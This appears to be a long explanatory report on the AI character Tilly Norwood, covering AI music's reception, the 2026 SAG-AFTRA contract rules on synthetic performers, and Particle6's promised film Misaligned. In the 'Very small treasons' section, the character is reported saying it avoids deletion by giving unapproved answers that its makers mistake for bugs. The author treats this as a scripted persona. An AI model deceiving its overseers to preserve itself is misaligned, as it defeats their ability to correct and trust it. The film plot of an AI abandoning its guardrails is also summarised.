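If acting works like music, the 56% will shrink when people see an AI performance they enjoy. But it may not, since Edelblum and Poe did not find the same pattern when they tested poetry. *Selling Advice* (Lewis, 2026) quotes the abstract of a much larger project (16 experiments, 27,491 people) that found a consistent AI penalty for creative writing. Edelblum and Poe's own paper, *Liking Without Endorsing*, argues that music is unusual because it works so directly on the emotions that people stop caring who made it once they hear it. A film performance also works on the emotions, but the audience has to care about a particular person for two hours, and none of this research tested whether that makes a difference.

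### AI acts with an audience

The Velvet Sundown showed in 2025 that AI music could attract many listeners. It looked like a psychedelic rock band of four shaggy-haired men, and it put two albums on Spotify in June. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reports that the songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalized playlist. On 25 June a Reddit user said the band was entirely AI-generated. By then it had about 300,000 monthly listeners, according to the blog of the headset maker VIVE, which is not a strong source.

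News coverage followed, and a fake spokesman fooled Rolling Stone. In early July, the people behind the band admitted that it was a "synthetic music project". Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* dates the admission to July 3. The band had more than a million monthly listeners by then, according to AFP's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band admits* (2025).

Most of the first 300,000 listeners didn't know what they were hearing. They seem to have found the songs acceptable, but they didn't necessarily love them, since Spotify counts anyone who plays a song once in four weeks as a monthly listener. Many of the later listeners had presumably read that the band might be fake and wanted to hear for themselves, much as people went to look at Tilly Norwood. The million monthly listeners therefore show that a bland AI song can pass without complaint when nobody has announced what it is, but not that people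 like music they know to be AI.

Two other AI acts reached Billboard's charts that autumn. Breaking Rust topped the country downloads chart, which takes few sales now that most people stream. Xania Monet, an R&B singer whose lyrics are written by the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, reached a radio chart. Jones spoke openly about using Suno, so people who had read about Monet knew the music was made with AI, but someone who only heard the song on the radio may well not have.

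These acts sang about the usual subjects of their genres, and listeners could forget about AI or never find out. Tilly Norwood's "Take the Lead", by contrast, is about AI from the first verse to the last, a difference that has little to do with sound.

### What Deezer's figures show

Most AI music attracts few listeners. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in autumn 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, with bots playing tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. If the 85% still held in 2026, genuine listening to AI music made up less than half a percent of Deezer's streams.

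AI music's low share of streams on Deezer doesn't show that the public has rejected it. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for the low share. The Velvet Sundown found its listeners through that sort of recommendation. The comparison between uploads and streams is also uneven, because the uploads are all new, while the streams include decades of songs people already love. Most new songs by unknown human musicians go almost unheard as well.

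The fraud figure measures uploaders' behaviour. Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent in 2025, a far lower rate than for AI tracks, so many makers of AI tracks evidently never wanted human listeners. The figure is therefore not evidence about music made to please people. Deezer sells its detection tool to other companies, so it benefits when AI music looks like a serious problem, though there is no particular reason to doubt its counts.

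Deezer's planned switch for hiding AI music from search results may provide better evidence. In the 2025 survey, 45% of people who stream music said they would like to filter out AI music. Deezer promised the switch by the end of 2026, and the proportion of users who turn it on will show how many act on that preference.

### How far each explanation fits "Take the Lead"

No one has tested "Take the Lead" by telling some listeners that a human made it and others that AI did. The lyrics would spoil the experiment, since they are about being AI and no one would believe the human label. A researcher could keep the tune, arrangement and synthetic voice but replace the lyrics with ordinary ones about a broken heart. Judging by the blind tests, that version would probably get middling ratings. Suno's songs usually do about as well as those of little-known human musicians, and even Fear saw some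 promise in this one. The tune is therefore unlikely to explain why critics called it the worst song ever.

The AI label explains more, but the average penalty for it in the experiments is too small to account for such harsh reviews. However, reviewers aren't average listeners, and several of Norwood's had strong opinions about AI actors before the song existed. In the experiment by Stammer and colleagues, a person's attitude to AI was a better predictor of how much they liked the music than their personality or musical knowledge, although it explained only about a seventh of the variation between people. The heise online reviewer and the admirers on Instagram also knew she was AI, yet they enjoyed the video.

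Poor workmanship, such as the misspelt sign, explains the reaction to the video better than it explains the reaction to the song. The AI label probably affects the reaction to the video too, because viewers who know that AI made it look for flaws such as moving freckles, which few people look for in a human performer's video.

A good part of the anger was about the song's message and who delivered it, so neither explanation accounts for it. If a human technology executive had hired a fine singer and a real orchestra to tell worried actors not to fall behind, the actors would still have been insulted. The result in *Moral echoes* is consistent with this, since a maker's bad behaviour hurt a song's reception more than the maker being an AI did.

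People can dislike something for being AI without being prejudiced. One listener in the experiment by Stammer and colleagues wrote that AI music "undermines and abuses artists". This is an objection to how companies make the music, and it would still apply if the listener liked the music in a blind test, just as someone can object to a sweatshop shirt that fits perfectly. Paying the artists might resolve the objection, but better software wouldn't.

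## The actors' contract negotiated while the video came out

When "Take the Lead" came out on 10 March 2026, the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was negotiating whether Hollywood studios could cast a character like Norwood, and what it would cost them. The union had opened talks on 9 February with the AMPTP, which bargains for the major American studios and streaming services. They paused on 15 March, resumed on 27 April and reached a deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026).

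There is no evidence that the video affected the talks. They paused on the day of the Oscars only because the studios had talks scheduled with the Writers Guild, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* explains. The union kept a media blackout, so outsiders don't know whether any negotiator mentioned the song. The union's best-known idea for dealing with synthetic performers, which is named after Norwood, was circulating before the talks began.

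### What the 2023 contract already required

The previous contract ended a 118-day strike in 2023, in which AI was one of the main disputes. It required studios to get a performer's informed consent, and pay fairly, before using a digital replica. Its rules on synthetic performers were much weaker, requiring a studio that wanted to use one to notify the union and bargain over "any appropriate considerations". In American labour law, a duty to bargain requires good-faith negotiation but not agreement, so a studio could probably have negotiated and then gone ahead without the union's approval.

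Some members thought at the time that this conceded too much. The actor and director Satu Runa, quoted in Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Contract Falls Short on AI*, wanted the union to oppose synthetic performers altogether and said, "We shouldn't normalize it." By September 2025 the union sounded more like Runa. In its statement on Norwood, reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025), it said it was "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics". But a ban would have required the studios' agreement, which was never likely because they were already experimenting with AI.

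### The "Tilly tax"

The union wanted to remove the financial reason for using synthetic performers rather than ban them. It proposed a fee, the "Tilly tax," that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor, Swezey (2026) reported in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* during the pause in the talks. "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans," said Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator.

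TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the fee would have required a production using a synthetic performer to pay a compensation fund what it would have paid a union member to play the part.

Under one of the new contract's standard deals for guest actors, the minimum for a supporting role in a half-hour comedy is $12,889 an episode, or $38,667 for three episodes. Without the tax, a studio that used a synthetic performer instead would save that money, less whatever it spent on licensing and generating the character. With the tax, it would pay the $38,667 into the fund and still have to pay for the character, so it would use a synthetic performer only for some reason other than price.

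The scheme is simple and would avoid arguments about whether a synthetic performer was artistically justified. It works best for small and medium-sized parts, where actors earn the union minimum or not much more. It is harder to apply to a leading role, because stars negotiate their own fees and nobody can say what an actor who was never hired would have asked for. This is not a serious weakness, because actors in small parts had the most to fear.

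The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was a "nonstarter" because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and studios have always been reluctant to write rules for technology they haven't yet used. This explanation is a little weak, since the payment would cost the studios nothing if they didn't use synthetic performers. They more likely wanted to keep that option open and knew that unions seldom give up a payment once they have won it.

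SAG-AFTRA had already won something similar in advertising. It listed provisions that "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers" among the highlights of its 2025 commercials contract. The union's board approved that contract in the spring, some months before Norwood's first sketch, so the idea behind the tax did not come from the character, although its name did.

### What the studios agreed to instead

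The terms the studios accepted appear in the union's summary, which agents received as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). These terms build on the 2023 duty to notify and bargain. The studios agree to "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and that human performers will keep doing the work the contract covers. This is mostly a statement of values, though an arbitrator might use it to settle a doubtful case.

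Under the main new term, studios agree that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must show this value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. They also accept a strict schedule for giving notice and bargaining.

If a studio breaks any of these commitments, the union can take the studio to arbitration, where a neutral outsider hears both sides and decides. The union can ask for damages, which are "not necessarily" limited to what a human actor would have earned in the part.

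The comparison with a digital replica is probably the strongest part of the deal. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetic performers by describing something too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. A digital replica of a union member can do the same things, but the member has to consent and be paid. Crabtree-Ireland sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If so, a synthetic performer's main remaining advantages are that nobody has to consent or be paid, which is why the union objects to it.

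The summary also describes a change for actors who follow the song's advice and build an AI version of themselves. The old contract left the fee to negotiation when a studio used a replica that a performer had made independently. The new one sets a minimum fee at the day performer rate and adds residuals, which are further payments actors receive when a production is shown again or sold elsewhere. Van der Velden's argument for digital twins depends on actors receiving the money their twins earn, and this term makes that a bit more likely.

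The contract does far less about the complaint the union had put first in 2025, that companies train AI on performers' work without permission or pay. A studio that is paid to license its films or series to an outside company for training a commercial AI system must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". This doesn't guarantee performers any money, and it doesn't address companies that never asked for a licence. According to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*, the writers got similar terms in April, which require notice of such licences but no payment to writers whose scripts are used for training.

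### Casting Norwood in a comedy

Suppose an AMPTP studio is making that half-hour comedy in early 2027 and wants Norwood to play the heroine's flatmate in three episodes.

The rules apply only to what the contract calls a "Synthetic", a digital asset made with generative AI for a role in which the studio has hired no human performer. It must clearly look like a real performer, and be meant to, without being recognisable as any particular one. No real person may supply its voice. Norwood as she appeared in "AI Commissioner", where software generated the performances, would very probably qualify. The studio might argue that a character famous for being artificial can't give the impression of being human, but the definition seems to be about appearance, and the flatmate would look like a real woman.

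Norwood in "Take the Lead" is a harder case, because van der Velden acted the part through performance capture. If the studio hired her, or any other actor, to play the flatmate that way, a human performer would have the role and Norwood would apparently no longer count as a Synthetic. Hiring someone just to speak the lines would have the same effect. The studio would then owe that person union pay and conditions, so the rules would still have protected one job, though it might not be the same kind of job. A voice actor could replace an actress who would have appeared on screen, and one performer with several digital faces could play several parts.

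The definition could also fail to cover Norwood if an arbitrator decided that she was recognisable as Briony Monroe, the Scottish actress who says Particle6 copied her likeness. The studio would then probably have to follow the rules on digital replicas instead, starting with getting Monroe's consent.

If the studio wants a fully generated Norwood with a generated voice, it notifies the union and bargaining begins. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process, including any arbitration, to take about a month, which seems optimistic for a contested case. Even a month would be awkward, because under the guest deal a human actor's work on three episodes has to fit into 54 days. The studio would be arranging sets, crew and other actors' dates without knowing who was playing the flatmate.

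Next, the studio has to explain what Norwood adds. It could say that she is cheaper, but the test is value to the production, and savings mainly benefit the studio. A studio short of money might use van der Velden's argument that savings from AI can rescue a film. It could also say that Norwood is famous and that casting her would bring wide press coverage, which neither an unknown actress nor a replica of that actress could match. It is unclear whether publicity counts as value to a comedy, because the contract has no agreed definition of "significant additional value".

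The studio would probably lose the argument for an ordinary flatmate, but it would have a much stronger case if the script made the flatmate an AI actress. Crabtree-Ireland cited a synthetic character as one reason producers give for using a synthetic performer, and the studio could also argue that the part was never a "human role".

The bargaining could end with the studio hiring a person, or with the union accepting Norwood in return for money, which would amount to a Tilly tax for one production. If the two sides couldn't agree and the studio used her anyway, the union could go to arbitration. The summary mentions damages as the remedy, so the studio might well be able to broadcast the episodes and pay afterwards.

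How well this deters a studio depends on the likely damages and the union's chance of winning. If the union had an even chance of winning $77,334, twice the human actor's minimum, the studio would expect to pay $38,667 on average, the same as under the tax. If the arbitrator would award only the minimum, the expected cost would be half as much, and using Norwood could still look like a bargain. These odds and awards are invented, and the example omits legal fees, delay and bad publicity, all of which favour the union. Still, a tax would have cost the studio the full amount every time, but the adopted system costs more than that only if arbitrators are generous or the union wins nearly every case.

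### A film made in London

The contract did not apply to "Take the Lead". It covers films, scripted prime-time drama, streaming and new media, and binds only the companies that have signed it. Particle6, a London company outside the AMPTP, did not have to notify the union before releasing a music video. The contract also would not apply to Norwood's film, *Misaligned*, if Particle6 makes it without an American studio as producer.

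The contract could still affect such a film indirectly. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work, even abroad, for producers who haven't signed one of its agreements, so Particle6 would have trouble casting Hollywood actors opposite Norwood without accepting union terms. If an American studio that had signed the contract hired Particle6 to supply Norwood for its own production, the contract would apply. It probably wouldn't apply to a studio that only bought the finished film to distribute, because that studio wouldn't have produced it.

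The rules therefore apply to the productions in which Norwood was least likely to appear. Van der Velden had already said that she turned down traditional film roles for the character. The contract matters to actors more because of the lesser-known synthetic performers that studios might create themselves than because of Norwood.

### A loose test and no strike until 2030

The members ratified the contract on 4 June 2026 by 91.42% to 8.58%, on a turnout of 19.25%, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. RedShark News asked how strong a mandate this was, which is fair, though members who strongly oppose a contract usually vote against it. The result is weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms, because the same ballot covered pay rises of 3% a year and a long-disputed merger of two pension plans, which drew the best-organised opposition.

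Critics inside the union worried that the test for synthetic performers was too vague to restrain the studios. Crabtree-Ireland replied that the vagueness helps the union. He told TheWrap that companies are uncertain about AI too, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent", because a studio that goes ahead risks an arbitrator disagreeing with it. In France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), he conceded that the rule was not quite a prohibition but called it "a very strong disincentive".

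He is probably right about the first few cases. A studio with an ordinary role to fill has little reason to become the test case when it could just hire someone. A company that plans to use synthetic performers in dozens of productions would be less deterred, since one arbitration could show it where the limit is. Once an arbitrator has ruled, much of the uncertainty will be gone, and if the ruling favors the studio, every other studio could use the same argument.

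The phrase "do not intend" is also weak. A studio could say that it had no such intention when it signed, but that circumstances have changed. The union can answer that the summary treats these statements as commitments, with damages if a studio violates them. That is the more natural reading, but a plain promise not to do it would have been safer. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, was more patient, telling TheWrap that the system lets both sides work out the rules on real projects and prepares for something more concrete in the next contract.

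The contract runs until 30 June 2030, and *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the union will be unable to call a strike over synthetic performers before then. Some members thought a four-year term was a mistake when AI was changing so fast. Crabtree-Ireland himself told the news agency AFP, in an interview that France 24 carried, that the tools had "advanced so much in the last three years".

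The studios had asked for the longer term to avoid a repeat of the 2023 strikes. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) defends the extra year by saying the union agreed to it only after the employers made it worthwhile. In remarks quoted in Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland also said the AI terms had to be good enough to leave the union confident about its members over four years.

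The extra year without strikes matters less than the headlines suggested. Under a normal three-year contract, the union would still have had to wait until the middle of 2029 to strike. Unions usually give up strikes for the length of a contract, and the actors' union got pension money and higher residuals in return.

Actors have more reason to worry that a strike in 2030 will be less effective than the one in 2023, which hurt the studios because they couldn't film without actors. Under the new contract, a studio can't use a member's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the member could refuse to work. But that rule doesn't cover synthetic performers, which aren't replicas of anyone and don't strike. If they are good enough to carry a series by 2030, the union will be trying to restrict them after they have already weakened the strike, its best means of doing so.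 That is an argument for having settled the matter in 2026, though the studios had little reason to accept tougher terms because a walkout never seemed likely, according to *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026).

### Labels on advertisements

The union has also sought help from state legislatures, at least for advertising. In the spring of 2026, SAG-AFTRA's *A Letter From the National Executive Director* (2026) reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had recently come to the union's New York office to sign a law requiring disclaimers on advertisements that use synthetic performers. The union's secretary-treasurer, Michelle Hurd, had testified in Sacramento for a similar California bill, SB 1050.

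A state law can apply to companies that never signed a union contract, including an advertiser that hired Norwood for a campaign in New York. The law would hardly trouble that advertiser, which would be hiring her only because she is AI. The disclaimer matters more for an anonymous woman in a shampoo advertisement, whom viewers would otherwise take for a real model. The advertiser has to disclose that she isn't real, but can still use her.

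## What became of the character after the song

On 13 March 2026, three days after "Take the Lead" came out, van der Velden told TheWrap that Hollywood directors were "working" with Tilly Norwood and that people would see the character act within a couple of months. By December, Norwood had given interviews to CNN, NBC News and Piers Morgan as a talking computer program, but had still not appeared in a feature film.

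Van der Velden was fairly cheerful about the backlash. She called the death threats a "low point", but said that art is supposed to make people feel something and that hatred is "still an emotion". Nobody should get death threats over a comedy sketch, but her argument is a weak defence of the character, because many things that aren't art also make people feel something.

She conceded that the early clips had been rough. TheWrap thought the anger had faded partly for that reason and partly because Hollywood was now more worried about software that lets anyone put real stars in any scene. Someone using Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, had quickly made a convincing clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise in a fist fight, and the studios had sent cease-and-desist letters.

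### Acting in pyjamas

In the same interview, van der Velden backed away from the idea of Norwood as an independent actor. She now saw the character as an avatar she could perform through, as she had in the video, and thought other actors could do the same with digital twins of themselves.

Suppose an actress in Manchester gets a part in a medieval drama. She already owns a digital twin that a company made from pictures and recordings of her. She performs her scenes in front of a camera in her pyjamas, without make-up. Software transfers her movements and expressions to the twin, and AI tools add the make-up, costume, castle and lighting. If she has a good contract, the production pays her both for the performance and to license the twin. Van der Velden thinks a lot of actors would enjoy this because it is "more like a rehearsal room", where they can focus on the emotion and forget how they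 look.

Some actors would surely benefit from having a digital twin. An actor who is ill or has small children could take parts that now require weeks on location. Famous actors have the most to gain financially, since people already pay for their faces and voices. Matthew McConaughey, for example, invested in the voice company ElevenLabs and worked with it on a digital copy of his voice. A little-known actor's twin is worth much less, because a producer who doesn't need a particular face can generate a new one, unless a union contract requires the producer to justify it.

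Van der Velden also suggested that unknown actors could make their names by supplying the movements for a famous character, as the voice actresses and singers of the Netflix animation *KPop Demon Hunters* did through their voices. But audiences heard those women's own voices. An actor who supplies only the movements behind a digital face may give audiences nothing to recognise in her next job. Make-up artists and costume makers have even less reason to like the plan, because the software does their work too.

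The technology may not be ready, either. Guy Ronen, chief operating officer of the AI start-up Arcana Labs, told TheWrap that AI still struggled with live action, especially the nuances of an actor's performance.

### *Misaligned*

On Monday 6 July, Particle6 announced that it had begun developing its first feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026) points out that the title refers to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

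According to Televisual's account of the film's plot, Tilly lives in the Tillyverse and has no body or childhood, but she can draw on everyone else's experience. A seductive bot from the dark web persuades her to abandon the built-in limits on her behaviour, and she starts to want things for herself. She becomes more human and more famous, but also ashamed that her makers built her out of all of humanity. Euronews' *Controversial AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood to make feature film debut* (2026) told readers to prepare to roll their eyes.

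The heroine's shame is the most interesting part of the plot, because she feels guilty about the same thing the unions complain about, her training data. Van der Velden seems less ashamed. Celebitchy's *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood on why it isn’t paid* (2026) quotes at length from her September interview with NBC News, in which she said she didn't know what had gone into the third-party tools behind Norwood's acting, and assumed it was "everything and anything of humankind, including my own work". She had made peace with this by deciding that people now had to build "greater and better" things on top. That may satisfy an actress who owns the company using the tools, but it offers nothing to an extra whose work also went into them.

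Particle6 calls the production a hybrid. Drop Media's *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned* (2026) reports that the company planned to recruit directors, writers, editors and other crew from the wider industry, train them in AI and have them work alongside AI specialists. The news agency AFP, in Ajker Patrika's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film*, described a film made entirely with AI but with help from human writers, technicians and actors. The actors might provide voices, movements or digital twins.

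Later that month, van der Velden argued that Norwood was creating work. CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* reports that her team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI, and that her hires included actors. The company had a little over 30 staff at the time, so it had added roughly 25 jobs. Those jobs are real, but the company's payroll can't show how many people its clients have stopped hiring.

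In July *Misaligned* was in "early development", and Particle6 was still signing up its main collaborators. Films can spend years at that stage, and many never get past it. In late November the character was still talking about it as a film in the making.

### The acting debut

Norwood had not, by any ordinary standard, made the acting debut that Particle6 promised for 2026. In September, the character's website listed *Misaligned* and a short film called *Architectrix* as in development. It also listed a 2026 film called *Audition Tape*, with no description.

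The tape may come from a series of AI test scenes that Norwood acted in before July. Particle6 made those scenes partly to find out whether she could carry a story as the lead. If the tape counts as acting, the company kept its promise in a narrow sense, but actors make audition tapes in the hope of getting a debut. In October 2025 Michigan Public had found only monologues to the camera, and the company's announcements up to December 2026 did not settle whether she could play a scene with someone else.

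Van der Velden was still turning down traditional films for Norwood in September, despite a "huge number" of offers over the previous year, according to Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026). Van der Velden is the only source for the offers, as she was for the talent agencies' interest a year earlier.

Her claim about Hollywood directors has slightly better support. Taylor's (2026) *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With ‘Lion King’ Director Rob Minkoff* reported on 25 September that Minkoff was joining Particle6 for a feature called *Storm Dogs*. GeekTyrant's *STORM DOGS Film Project Teams THE LION KING Director Rob Minkoff* said only that he was in "advanced discussions" to develop and executive produce the film, which stars five dogs who face a massive storm with a toddler. Minkoff is a Hollywood director, but he would be working with Norwood's owners rather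 than with Norwood.

Particle6 seems to have done better than Norwood, who may have been useful mostly as an advertisement for the company. IBC reports that Xicoia hired Mark Whelan, a former Amazon Prime Video executive, as head of strategy and operations. In September van der Velden said Particle6 had grown eightfold and was busy with advertising, co-productions and advising other studios on AI, according to The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland* (2026).

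### A fifteen-page prompt

Particle6 largely kept another promise, to make the character talk. In late 2025 The Ankler reported that Norwood would be able to "think all on her own" the following year, and RNZ's *AI actress Tilly Norwood could soon do her own interviews* carried a similar forecast. By June 2026 the celebrity profiler Taffy Brodesser-Akner had interviewed the character for The New York Times. In the LaineyGossip column *Taffy Brodesser-Akner's interview with AI "actress" Tilly Norwood is absolutely haunting*, Sarah (2026) thought Brodesser-Akner sounded "completely defeated" by the end.

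The talking version, which Particle6 calls "Talking Tilly", is mainly a 15-page prompt that van der Velden refined over thousands of attempts. In an interview for Fortune, *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026), van der Velden says the prompt works equally well on any of the major large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so there is no special Tilly Norwood model.

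Talking characters of this kind usually work as follows. One program turns the visitor's spoken question into text, while a camera supplies still pictures. The language model receives the prompt, the conversation so far, the question and the latest picture, and writes a reply in character. Other programs speak the reply and move the face to match. All of this has to happen within a second or two, or the conversation stalls.

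Edwards met the character at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon in November. It greeted him as "Jim in the pink shirt" and identified where he was, apparently from a logo behind him. It also complimented van der Velden's hair, and she told him that nobody had programmed the compliment. The prompt gives the character a warm personality, and the model applied that to what the camera showed. The company doesn't write the individual lines, but "think all on her own" overstates what the character does, since any chatbot given a persona makes up its own lines.

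Live conversation also removes what van der Velden considers the human art in her work. For a film, her team can reject a hundred clips and keep the best one, but in an interview everybody hears the first attempt.

### Live interviews

The character was better at chatting than at acting. When CNN interviewed it on 8 September, it described the reporter's clothes and introduced itself in French, but it didn't immediately recognise van der Velden when she came on screen and couldn't act out an emotion on request (fnnews, 2026). Choi (2026), in *AI Actor Holds Video Interview with Media*, also judged that the conversation went well but the impromptu acting didn't. In *Tilly Norwood*, an article for HuffPost Greece, Ζώταλη (2026) reports that the character answered questions in French, Italian and German at a virtual press conference on 14 September but refused to improvise.

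The design probably explains this weakness, which is awkward in an actress. A language model produces words, which is most of what an interview needs. Playing grief would require the voice and face to do something unusual at once, with nobody there to choose the best take. According to fnnews, getting the performance the company wants still takes specific instructions and several rounds of revision. The refusal to improvise may even have been a rule in the prompt, meant to prevent a bad attempt.

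The character's answers to reporters were also unreliable. It told NBC News that it "wasn't trained on real human performances", but van der Velden told NBC that she assumed the tools had learned from everything. Her account is much more plausible. Language models often state falsehoods confidently, but this claim concerned the central point of the dispute, and Particle6 had made the character available to reporters to answer such questions. The character also told NBC that film-makers didn't need its consent for any scene, presenting as a convenience what Jameela Jamil had objected to in 2025. It agreed that brands might find it "a bit safer" than human performers who go off script.

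The best-known mishap came on 18 September, when Piers Morgan interviewed the character with the Scottish actor Tom Conti. Conti asked whether the other actors in *Misaligned* were real. The A.V. Club's *Tilly Norwood glitches out on Piers Morgan Uncensored* (2026) describes a long silence, after which Conti repeated the question and got an answer about writers, directors and editors. When he remarked that the character hadn't understood, it said the other actors were "all digital twins, just like me", although Norwood is not a twin of anyone. It then switched to Cantonese in the middle of a sentence. *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Stuns Piers Morgan After Glitching Mid-Interview* (Bryant, 2026) describes Morgan as stunned. He asked why it had switched, and the character blamed "a little hiccup".

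Van der Velden told Deadline she guessed that Tilly had wanted to show off her languages, and added, "She is autonomous, after all." Alston (2026), in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Starts Speaking Cantonese Mid-Interview*, took this as a claim that the switch was no accident. It sounds more like a comedian joking to cover an awkward moment. Multilingual models sometimes switch languages by mistake, and there was no reason to answer Conti in Cantonese. Alston also reports that conferences and other events had already booked Talking Tilly as a speaker, so admitting a malfunction might have been bad for business.

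A week later van der Velden took the character back to the Zurich Film Festival, where it told the audience that it would like to work with Tom Holland and Olivia Colman, but only if their digital twins joined it in an AI production. In Lisbon two months later, it told Edwards that it wanted a love interest, "but only if it's their digital twin joining me in an AI production". The wording was nearly the same both times, so Particle6's promise not to take real actors' work is probably in the character's prompt, and reporters are hearing the company's position in a friendlier tone when the character repeats it.

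### "Very small treasons"

Edwards asked the character whether it worried about being deleted. It said not really, and compared deletion to being put to sleep. When he asked how it would avoid deletion, it claimed it had already started by "practicing some very small treasons", by which it meant giving unapproved answers that its makers mistook for bugs. It said it probably wasn't allowed to deceive the people it worked with, but it preferred to call this "a creative interpretation of the truth". Fortune mentioned both the lying and the deletion in its headline.

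The exchange reflects a scripted personality and is not evidence of what a machine intends. Van der Velden told Edwards that an "affinity with a little lie or a tiny deception" was in the prompt as part of Norwood's personality, and that the character hadn't developed it independently. A model that follows such a prompt will give mischievous answers to questions about deletion, much as an actor playing Iago will talk about betraying Othello. Researchers who study whether AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down learn little from a system told to play a liar. They also need to look at what a system does as well as what it says, and Edwards reports only what Norwood said.

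Van der Velden added that the character keeps to its guardrails and "behaved as we intended". She said it was following its prompt when it talked about treason in November, though she had called it autonomous when it broke down on television in September. The prompt is a much better explanation, and it applies to the September breakdown too, although nobody intended the character to speak Cantonese.

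Whether or not van der Velden planned it, a headline about a scheming Tilly Norwood is good publicity for the company's film *Misaligned*, because its heroine abandons her guardrails.

### What Tilly Norwood was for

In July 2025, van der Velden said that stardom like Scarlett Johansson's was "the aim of what we're doing", according to WDEF's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Sparks Hollywood Controversy At Film Festival Debut*. On LinkedIn she wrote that budgets were shrinking and that audiences cared about the story, "not whether the star has a pulse". By November she had limited that ambition to the AI genre, as she also told Sky News in an interview carried by V2 Radio.

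In March 2026 she described the character as a test of AI's creative limits. She told TheWrap that she had designed Norwood to start a conversation and raise awareness of the technology, and had wanted to use her to play many different parts without the unpleasant side of fame. By September Particle6 was calling Norwood an "awareness project" on the website. There, the company has the character say that last year's message was "look what this can do" and this year's is "look what this needs", meaning international cooperation and rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure.

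There are good reasons to think that van der Velden's change of mind was sincere. Death threats and a worldwide row would make most people reconsider. If the film offers were real, turning them down presumably cost her money. She had also talked about ethics before September 2026. In remarks that appear to date from late 2025, she told Good Morning America that the creative industries should control the technology's guidelines and ethics, so that technology companies couldn't impose them.

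But she has not presented it as a change of mind. When she announced *Misaligned*, she said that the ambition for Norwood had "always been" to show the creative industry what AI could do. In Zurich she said she had made the character as an alternative to writing "a boring white paper". Neither statement fits easily with the earlier aim of making Norwood the next Scarlett Johansson. The new account is also good marketing, because a company that advises studios on AI benefits from looking responsible, and if the aim was to get people talking, she can count even the insults as success.

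The rules on the website would cost Particle6 little. The company says Norwood copies nobody, and rules on consent and likeness would help its business of making digital twins with actors' permission. The rules don't cover pay or training data, which were the union's first complaint and would be expensive for Particle6 to fix.

Most likely, Van der Velden lowered her ambitions for Norwood after the protests, and the company then described the new position as the original plan. The company's call for rules on consent would be more convincing if it named its video tools and used only those whose makers had licensed their training material.
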